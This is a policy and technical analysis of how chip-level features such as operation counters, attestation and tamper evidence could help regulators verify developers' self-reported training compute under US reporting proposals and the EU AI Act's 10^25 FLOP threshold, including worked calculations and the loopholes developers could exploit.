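# Hardware features needed for domestic licensing and reporting of frontier AI training runs

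## What the regulator has to confirm, and about whom

Developers make a large AI model through a training run, a long calculation that occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some governments now attach legal duties to the largest of these runs. The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and an American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26. Laws like these classify models by operation count, which the regulator gets from the developer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the American, European and British arrangements and found that all of them rely on self-reported figures. None has an independent technical means of checking that a figure is right or that a developer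 has disclosed every relevant run.

Chips could supply some of the missing evidence. Engineers have proposed chips that count their operations, record what they ran, sign reports about it, or won't run without a permit. A national regulator may not need all of this, because it can also demand documents, send auditors, read electricity bills and listen to employees, and it can locate and fine the companies it oversees. How much the hardware must add depends on what the regulator has to confirm, and about whom.

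### Measuring a training run

During training, software feeds a neural network data in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce its errors. Each adjustment takes an immense amount of multiplication and addition, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a chip. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, under a stated rule for what counts. These rules differ, and the EU's is broader than most. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

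No chip works at its full rated speed for long. It waits for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and the share of peak speed that a workload achieves is its utilisation. So:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Multiplying the number of chips by the hours each is in use gives chip-hours, which cloud companies already count for billing. The chip maker's datasheet gives the peak speed. Utilisation is harder to determine because it depends on the developer's own software and doesn't appear on invoices. When planning a run, developers also routinely calculate its total compute from the model's design and the amount of training data.

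One example is a run of 10^26 FLOP on the H100, a widely used data-centre chip. NVIDIA (2024), the dominant designer of AI chips, rates it at 2,000 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. That rating assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, and according to a footnote in the datasheet, the rate without it is half as high, or about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

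10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

At 40% utilisation, a 90-day training run needs about 32,000 H100s to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and about 3,200 to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. In 90 days, 32,000 H100s would perform 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%, so the regulator cannot tell from the bill alone whether the run crossed the 10^26 threshold.

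Training runs need less hardware with newer chips. The table compares the two generations, using NVIDIA's published figures for its current Rubin chip, which it sells in racks of 72. FP8 and NVFP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit number formats, which trade precision for speed.

| Chip and number format | Peak FLOP per second, without sparsity | Chip-days for 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation | Chips for a 90-day run |
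|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 1 × 10^15 | 2.9 million | 32,000 |
| H100, FP8 | 2 × 10^15 | 1.4 million | 16,000 |
| Rubin, BF16 | 4 × 10^15 | 720,000 | 8,000 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 165,000 | 1,800 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 35 × 10^15 | 83,000 | 900 |

A real run would probably fall short of 40% utilisation in the smaller formats, so the lower rows are optimistic. Even so, NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site includes 40,000 Rubin chips, which at 40% utilisation would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days in BF16 and about four days in FP8. An inspector who visited once a quarter could easily arrive after the run had ended, so some record of the run has to outlast it.

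### Why the law counts compute

Training compute is a more practical starting point for a law against dangerous models than tests for danger, although such tests would be ideal. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that testers have no agreed method, can show that a capability exists far more easily than that it does not, and can start only after the developer has spent the money. Developers can estimate compute before a run starts, and more compute generally brings lower error and more capable models, a regularity that researchers describe with "scaling laws". Compute is also expensive enough that a high compute threshold (the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies) would not apply to universities and small firms. The article estimates that 10^26 FLOP is roughly five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which cost "much more" than $100 million to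 develop, according to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

Training compute is only loosely linked to danger, though. The article cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, so increasingly capable models fit under a fixed threshold. Refinements after the main training run can add as much capability as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Some biology models may be risky at a tiny fraction of the general threshold, which is why the American order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Ansari, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, adds that a developer can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model for sale that stays below the threshold.

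For these reasons the article recommends treating the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. This makes the regulator's job easier in one respect, since the count only has to be accurate enough to put each run on the correct side of the threshold. An error of 20% would not change the classification of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it could change that of a run the developer reports at 9 × 10^25.

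### Reports and licences

A reporting duty lets a developer go ahead with training as long as it tells the regulator, while a licensing duty requires the regulator's approval before training starts. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists both among the rules that chip monitoring could support, and suggests that approval might depend on conditions such as better security against model theft or greater access for auditors. In the United States, the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required developers of the highest-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment.

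Licensing and reporting need different evidence. A report can come late, and a second report can correct the first. With a licence, the time at which training starts matters legally. A licence also rests on a forecast, since the run has used no compute when the developer applies. A developer might plan a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the licensing threshold, and not apply for a licence. If it liked the results and let the run continue, the run would cross the threshold with training already under way, and the regulator would need either a running total of compute or a chip that stops. Hardware proposals are similarly divided into licence gates, which stop or slow a chip unless it holds a valid authorisation, and after-the-fact logs, which are protected records of what the chip did for the regulator to read later.

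### Four claims in one filing

Whichever duty applies, the developer essentially makes four claims in its filing: that the run used the stated amount of compute, that this figure is for this run and not another, that any legally required licence was obtained before the run started, and that there were no other runs to declare.

To work out how much compute a training run used from the invoice for 32,000 chips, the regulator has to assume how heavily the chips were used. A counter on each chip would measure that utilisation directly.

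Tying that amount to a run is harder, because a count of operations doesn't show what they were for. The same 32,000 chips will also have done false starts, small experiments and inference (answering users with a finished model). To stay under a reporting limit, a developer could report a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP as two runs of 6 × 10^25, or report part of it as research. Ansari cites an analysis from RAND, an American research institute, in which the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory pass as 58 separate runs of 10^22. To detect such splitting, the regulator needs evidence that connects one stretch of training to the next, such as a record of which chips exchanged data or a fingerprint of the weights passed from one job to another.

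To confirm that a developer had a licence before it started a training run, the regulator needs a timestamp from the start of the run and a clock that the developer cannot adjust. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include real-time clocks among the parts that chips with these mechanisms may need, and warn that an owner might try to slow or speed up a clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. If the law requires only a report, the regulator just has to confirm that the developer filed it by the deadline.

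Completeness means that the declared runs were the only runs. Even full and honest detail about the declared runs cannot establish this, so researchers treat it as its own task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) has a separate goal of confirming that no large use of compute has gone undeclared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) divides the problem into hidden work on known chips and chips that the inspector does not know about, and addresses only the first. Much of this research is about treaties between states, but the same problem arises with a company's data centres.

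The usual approach is compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the developer proves that none of its workloads contributed to a run above the threshold, and that those workloads together account for the full capacity of its data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the developer has to show only that a large enough share of its chip-hours went to something other than a large training run.

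A company with 100,000 H100s has 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter, and a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation needs 2.9 million of them. To rule out such a run within the quarter, the company must account for a little over 6.1 million chip-days, or 68% of the total. But a developer could spread the run over a year, in which the same fleet has 36.5 million chip-days, and the share it must account for would rise to 92%. These figures assume the regulator has a full list of the company's chips. Shavit would get one by tracking chips from the factory onwards, while a domestic regulator may manage with purchase records and power contracts.

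### The security parts of a chip

Chip security normally protects the user against outsiders, but a licensing regulator needs it to guard against the user. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most existing protections address a different threat from this one. Nearly every proposal includes the same few parts.

The root of trust is the small part of a chip on which every other security check depends. It contains a built-in key, a secret number that the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public number, but producing one requires the secret number, so anyone who copies the secret number can forge the chip's signatures. The factory fuses keys into each H100, according to a RAND report that Ansari draws on. O'Gara and colleagues think it safer for the chip to generate its own pair of numbers, so that the secret one never exists anywhere else, and for a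 registry to hold the public one.

Firmware is the low-level software that operates the chip's circuits. The maker signs each version, and under secure boot the chip checks the signature at power-up and starts only if it is valid. This would stop a developer from installing a version that undercounts. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that hardware often lets its owner switch secure boot off, and that vendors who have tried to remove this option have left exploitable flaws.

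Attestation is a report, signed with a key held in the hardware, that states what a device is and what software it runs. A regulator who receives one from an uncompromised H100 knows that the chip is genuine and running approved firmware. The attestation does not establish that the numbers the firmware reports are true, because corrupted data can still carry a valid signature.

An operation counter records how many operations of a given kind a chip has performed. AI chips already have performance counters, which engineers use to find slow code, but the user can reset them. A regulator needs a counter that cannot be turned back and that keeps its value when the power goes off. Flash memory keeps its contents without power but is slow and wears out, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count to flash at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that stores enough charge to save the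 latest value if the power is cut. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a 64-bit counter that counted every operation would reach its maximum in about 13 hours, so a practical counter would have to tick once per large block of operations.

Someone might also open the hardware and tamper with it. O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-resistant hardware as hardware that makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not all. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector detect an attack quickly and cheaply, but does not prevent it. Tamper evidence is a more modest goal, and it works only if an inspector can enter the site and the offender has something to lose. A domestic regulator can usually count on both.

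### Who might cheat

A domestic law typically applies to a compliance-minded developer, meaning a lawful, profit-driven company that would break a rule only if the expected gain exceeded the expected penalty. A criminal group would never file a report, and the regulator could not enforce a fine against a hostile state.

Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers by what they can do to a chip. The weakest are commercial actors who want to avoid licensing costs or reporting. They would mostly attack the logic by altering firmware where secure boot is weak, reshaping a workload so that a classifier misclassifies it, or exploiting a flaw in the licence check. Signed firmware and a root of trust can in principle deal with these attacks, and the H100 already has both in some form. The second tier is well-funded non-state groups working from a country that leaves them alone. With commercially available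 equipment, they could read a secret key from tiny variations in a chip's power draw, or jolt its voltage as it checks a licence. The third tier is hostile states, which have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it with an ion beam. Nobody can do that to thousands of chips, and Ansari considers a backdoor planted during design or manufacture the more serious danger from states.

Shavit instead looks at willingness to break the rule. A "covert adversary" may benefit from breaking it, but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. O'Gara and colleagues use a finer scale from Aarne and colleagues. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In covertly adversarial settings, they spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. In openly adversarial settings, they do not care whether they are discovered.

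Frontier developers, the companies that matter most, have the same motives as other commercial actors but much more technical skill. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have chip-design projects, and a firm that designs its own chips employs people who could do much more than tweak firmware. The risk of exposure restrains such a firm, because doctoring 32,000 chips takes technicians, purchase orders and months of silence, and anyone involved could go to the regulator. It would sooner cheat in ways that could pass for judgement calls, such as understating utilisation, booking one run as two, or labelling the first week of training an "experiment".

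Physical defences are therefore less urgent at home than between rival states. Ansari goes further and holds that cloud providers' records, identity checks on their customers, software that classifies workloads and the power to cut off access are enough for reporting and licensing regimes like the European one and the former American one. This seems too quick. The classifiers reached 95% accuracy on cooperative workloads, but by Ansari's own account nobody has systematically tested them against a developer trying to fool them. Each provider's records also cover only its own services, and a developer that trains in its own data centres has no outside provider to keep records.

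## United States federal policy, 2023 to 2026: reporting without a check on chips

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on the largest AI training runs. Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry for national defence.

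The order (Federal Register, 2023) required reports from two groups. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models, or showing an intent to, had to describe their current and planned training, their security measures, who held the model's weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers look for a system's flaws. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set its own thresholds, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

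The cluster report was potentially the more useful of the two for an inspector, because the cluster is still there after the training run ends. But the threshold was 10^20 operations per second, which takes 100,000 H100s to reach. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A developer could complete the same run in 90 days with 32,000 H100s, and would then have to report the run but not the cluster, which falls well below the threshold.

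### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

On 26 January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed to make reporting routine. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches) and anyone in the country. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork.

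Four times a year, a company would email the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The company would have another 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. The questions would have to cover the topics in Biden's order and could also cover others.

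The bureau also adjusted the definitions, raising the network speed for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, and excluding sparsity from the speed calculation. It did not say which number format to use in that calculation. Ten thousand NVIDIA Rubin chips have a peak speed of 4 × 10^19 operations per second in BF16, well under the threshold, and 1.75 × 10^20 in FP8, well over it. The term "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster format, but a company could argue that it trains in the slower one.

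For training runs, the bureau specified that one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations. Chips commonly do both in a single step, so without this rule a developer could have counted steps and reported a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations as 9 × 10^25. The proposal included no other rules for calculating the total. Developers did not have to submit calculations, invoices or chip logs. They decided for themselves whether a run was above the threshold, and the correction procedure covered incomplete answers but not false ones. In the bureau's typical surveys, a company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct "to the best of the person's knowledge".

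The Bureau of Industry and Security had the power to check companies' answers. Its survey regulations let it inspect a company's records, premises and property, require the company to keep records, and take sworn testimony. Its staff could have counted racks in a data centre, compared chip purchases and electricity bills with the company's answers, recalculated the compute from the model's size and training data, and questioned engineers under oath. They could probably also have ordered developers to keep records of utilisation. But the proposal included no audits, no schedule of inspections and no rule about which records to keep. Courts might have resisted more intrusive checks, since the Act allows them only where they serve its own purposes, and the bureau spent much of the proposal explaining why AI models matter to weapons makers and other defence suppliers.

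The new section had no penalty clause of its own. Under the existing regulations, the bureau could subpoena a company that failed to answer and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. A person who wilfully failed to comply could face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. These penalties apply to people who do not answer a survey or request, but a company would have to send its quarterly email before the bureau requested anything. The bureau might therefore have had to rely on the statute itself to punish a company that never sent the email.

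A $10,000 fine is trivial next to the $100 million cost of a training run, but a prison term is serious, and lying to a federal agency is a separate crime with a longer sentence. A compliance-minded developer would therefore have had good reason not to invent a figure, but much less reason to avoid interpreting the counting rules in its own favour, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a debatable calculation was a wilful offence.

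### Revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148, which lists it as item (ggg) of section 2 (Federal Register, 2025). The OECD's database of AI policies (2026) instead credits Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later, as did Trump himself in an order of December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). But the text of Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Trump also named the order of 20 January in his March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, published with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

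Executive Order 14179 directed officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The reporting rule never took effect. It would have become section 702.7 of the commerce regulations, but part 702 still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition.

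In a December 2025 order, Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The order did not mention training compute or any means of checking a report.

### Voluntary arrangements in 2026

Federal policy has since shifted its focus from compute to what models can do. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told agencies to develop a classified test of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to ask whether a model qualifies and to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it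 to other trusted partners.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This denies agencies any licensing power under the section, but it cannot stop Congress from creating a licence. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, and interprets the clause more broadly, as forbidding that approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as "stopping short of formal licensing".

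Access to a model is better evidence of danger than a count of training operations. But the government gets access only if the developer offers it, and only once the model is nearly ready for release. The government learns nothing about the size of the run, or about models that the developer keeps for its own use. Outsiders also know little about how the arrangement works. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, advocates asked Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process.

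On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its fuller title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company commits to controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. There is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

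An auditor who looks at training controls might well come across a large run, but the auditor's task under the accord is to assess whether the controls work. None of the four commitments requires a company to tell the government how much compute it used, and none concerns the chips, although the company that designs most of those chips signed the accord. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

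A bipartisan congressional discussion draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. As of early October 2026, no federal statute or regulation required a developer to report a training run because of its size. The binding duties were in state laws, such as California's and New York's.

### Proposals for a federal licence

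Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published the best-known plan for a federal licence in September 2023. Under their framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Companies would register information about their models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit them. The framework mentioned hardware only in connection with export controls on rival countries. It had no compute threshold, so the oversight body would not have needed to measure a training run to decide who required a licence.

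The senators' later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, does use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above it would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over their code, training data, model weights and details of the training. Developers that did not comply could not release their models and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. These materials would be much stronger evidence than a quarterly email, because officials could use the model and its training data to estimate the compute themselves. But the bill would restrict release, not training, and it does not require chips to record anything. The department would also need some reason to suspect a developer that claimed to be below the threshold.

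The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a model bill from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, came closer to a true training licence because it would have required permits. It also called for reports on sales and transfers of high-performance AI chips. From these reports, the licensing agency could learn who had enough chips for a large run, but not how they used them.

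### What a developer's report could establish

The bureau could have trusted a notification that a run was above 10^26 operations, because a developer gains nothing by overstating its compute and triggering a reporting duty. It would have struggled with companies that didn't report or that claimed to be just below the threshold. If a run took 10^26 operations, purchase records and electricity bills could have ruled out a claim of 10^25. Checking a claim of 9 × 10^25 would have required utilisation records, which only the developer had.

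The proposed rule also made it harder to tie a compute total to a particular run. Biden's order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, whereas the bureau's rule applied to any "training run" above that figure. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 4 × 10^25 to refine it. The order would have required the developer to report the model. Under the rule, the developer could have argued that these were two runs, both below the threshold. An operation counter would not settle whether they were one run or two, but a better-drafted rule would.

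No licence existed, so the bureau did not need to check that a company had one before training. The bureau's reporting timetable would also have been too slow for licensing. A company that decided on a training run in late April and finished it in June would not have had to report it until 15 July, and the bureau might not have received answers to its questions until mid-August or later.

Completeness was the weakest point. A company that had notified the bureau of a run or cluster would have had to confirm, in each of the next seven quarters, that it had nothing more to report. A company that had never notified the bureau would not have had to send anything, so the bureau could not have distinguished an undeclared run from no run. A lower cluster threshold would have given inspectors a list of places to visit without any change to the chips. Inspectors would still have depended on the developer's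 logs, and on what its employees were willing to tell them, to find out whether a cluster had been answering users or training an undeclared model.

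## The European Union's AI Act: a compute total calculated by the developer

The European Union has a binding version of the reporting duty that the United States proposed and then dropped. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of general-purpose models whose training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's instructions for calculating training compute are far more detailed than the American bureau's. But developers still calculate the total themselves, and many of the Commission's rules depend on distinctions that a chip could not detect.

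### The presumption and the two-week deadline

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model qualifies once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The duties fall on the model's provider, which is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

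According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, apply this deadline even to runs that have not started. Providers allocate chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week period starts at that point. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring the model's actual and expected compute during training and afterwards. A provider that decides mid-run to train past the threshold must therefore notify the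 Commission within two weeks of that decision.

The developer does not have to wait for a reply, and the run could finish before the deadline for sending the notice. At 40% utilisation, the 40,000 Rubin chips in NVIDIA's 100-megawatt design would perform 10^25 FLOP in FP8 in about ten hours. However, a developer that held back its notice for two weeks could hardly claim to have sent it "without delay".

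In the notice, the provider must state the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it estimated that total. Providers upload the notice through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The guidelines don't require invoices or chip logs with the notice. A provider can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must comply with the extra duties while the Commission considers the argument.

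If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and impose a fine. It can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact. A provider that understated its compute total would therefore not avoid designation for long once it was selling an obviously capable model.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the regulation's most significant change as a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from those for general-purpose models. The Commission's annotated text marks no amendments to Article 52, and the summary in law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the 10^25 threshold. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. This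 is probably a mistake, since the contents it describes match the guidelines the Commission published on 18 July 2025.

### Two methods and a 30% margin

Providers can choose between two methods. The hardware-based method is the calculation from the first section: chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

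The architecture-based method ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic that the model requires. Training consists of forward passes, in which the model makes predictions from the data, and backward passes, in which the software works out how to adjust the weights. The provider multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each. For large "dense" language models, which use all their weights on every piece of text, the guidelines give a shortcut:

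training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass takes about four.

The shortcut does not suit every model. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion on each token, putting the full trillion into the formula would overstate its compute by a factor of about twenty. An official who wanted to check a developer's total would therefore need to know the model's design as well as its size.

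Whichever method the provider chooses, its total must be accurate, in its own best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. It must also document its assumptions and uncertainties, which an auditor can test. With a 30% margin, a provider could in good faith estimate just under the 10^25 threshold for a run that actually used almost 1.3 × 10^25, and not report it.

The guidelines also count all operations equally, whatever the number format, so switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic does not reduce a model's total. But anyone using the hardware-based method still has to know which format the chips used, because a chip's peak speed depends on it.

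### One run, counted both ways

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, using 5,000 H100s for 60 days. The architecture-based method puts the run below the threshold:

6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) = 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

For the hardware-based method, the company could borrow the figures that the Commission uses in its own H100 example, a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation. Sixty days is 5.18 million seconds, so:

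5,000 × (5.18 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 = 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP

The second total is 37% higher than the first and exceeds the threshold. The two would agree if utilisation were 36.5%, but the company may not have measured utilisation independently. Developers often calculate it by dividing the architecture-based total by the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed. If the company did this, the hardware-based method would give the same total as the architecture-based one.

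An operation counter would provide an independent measurement, but it might not show whether the company had to notify regulators. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, and recomputes them for the backward pass. If the company recomputed all of them, its chips would perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, or 1.25 × 10^25 in total. The chips' actual utilisation would be about 49%, and an accurate counter would show a total above the threshold. But the guidelines let providers leave out recomputed activations, so the legal total would still be 9.4 × 10^24 and the company would not have to notify anyone.

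The methods can differ by more than this. One of the Commission's worked examples is an unnamed language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. To get the same total from the architecture-based formula, the model would need about 108 trillion training tokens. The most the Commission gives for any other model in its list is 36 trillion, and with that many the formula gives 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the Commission's figure. Most likely, the chips were much less busy than the Commission assumed, or they spent some of those hours on other work.

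### What belongs in the total

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most published estimates cover only the final "pre-training" run, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a large body of data. The EU instead uses a cumulative total, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission's rule therefore also covers fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller and more specialised data.

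Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the provider does to it afterwards, or has done on its behalf, counts as work on the same model. A developer therefore could not report pre-training and refinement as two smaller runs, which the American proposal would have allowed.

Synthetic data, meaning training material that another model generates, is harder to classify. If the data is not public, the provider must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for samples it discarded. Suppose the company in the example had an older model with 400 billion parameters generate a trillion tokens, and kept the best tenth for training. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them took 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding this brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the rule covered only the samples the company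 kept, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24.

The company would have two ways to get back under the threshold. It could publish the synthetic data, because providers may leave out the compute used to generate public data. It could also claim that the rejected samples came from a failed experiment, because the guidelines exclude failed experiments in generating synthetic data but include discarded samples from successful ones. An operation counter would not show whether that claim was true, because the operations are the same in both cases.

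The table separates what a chip could measure from what the developer's files contain and what the law has to decide.

| Input or question | Could a chip measure it? | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in use | Yes | Provider supplies the figure |
| Utilisation | Yes, with an operation counter | Provider supplies the figure |
| Number format | Yes | All formats count equally |
| Number of chips | No, this takes a full list of chips | Provider supplies the figure |
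| Parameters and tokens | Not directly; they are in the developer's files | Provider supplies the figures |
| Recomputed activations | Legal choice | Provider may exclude them |
| Rejected samples of private synthetic data | Legal choice | Provider must include them |
| Public synthetic data | Legal choice | Provider may exclude it |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | Legal choice | Provider may exclude them |
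| Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | Legal choice | Provider may exclude it |
| Earlier training of weights that the model reuses | Legal choice | Provider must include it |

To check the legal choices, a regulator needs records of what each job was for. A counter with a separate total for each job would make those records easier to check, because the developer would have to assign every block of operations to a purpose and keep to that assignment. A single running total for each chip would be much less useful under the EU's rules.

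### Models built from other models

Distillation, the training of a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent", creates a larger gap than any of these, because the guidelines let the developer leave out the compute used to train the parent. If the 400-billion-parameter model in the example had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. None of that compute would count towards the smaller model's total, even though much of the smaller model's ability might come from it.

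The exclusion makes sense if the parent is also on the market, because its provider has already had to report it. But Ansari, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, described a route in which the developer never releases the parent. The Act covers models that providers place on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research, development or prototyping. However, the guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". The Commission could argue that producing training data for a commercial model is such a process, but the guidelines do not say so. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a developer could plausibly avoid reporting its largest training run.

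A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, which the Commission judges by whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the cutoff when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties itself.

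The test spares small firms that adapt large models, but it also lets compute build up without a notification. Suppose one company releases a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and three unconnected companies then modify it in turn, each adding 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Each modification uses 30% of the original compute, so none of the three companies becomes a provider under the test, yet the final model took a total of 1.71 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission calls the test indicative and promises to assess cases individually, so it might still intervene, but it would first have to notice the model. A counter on any one company's chips would show only that company's contribution. The guidelines also leave open whether one company's successive modifications add up.

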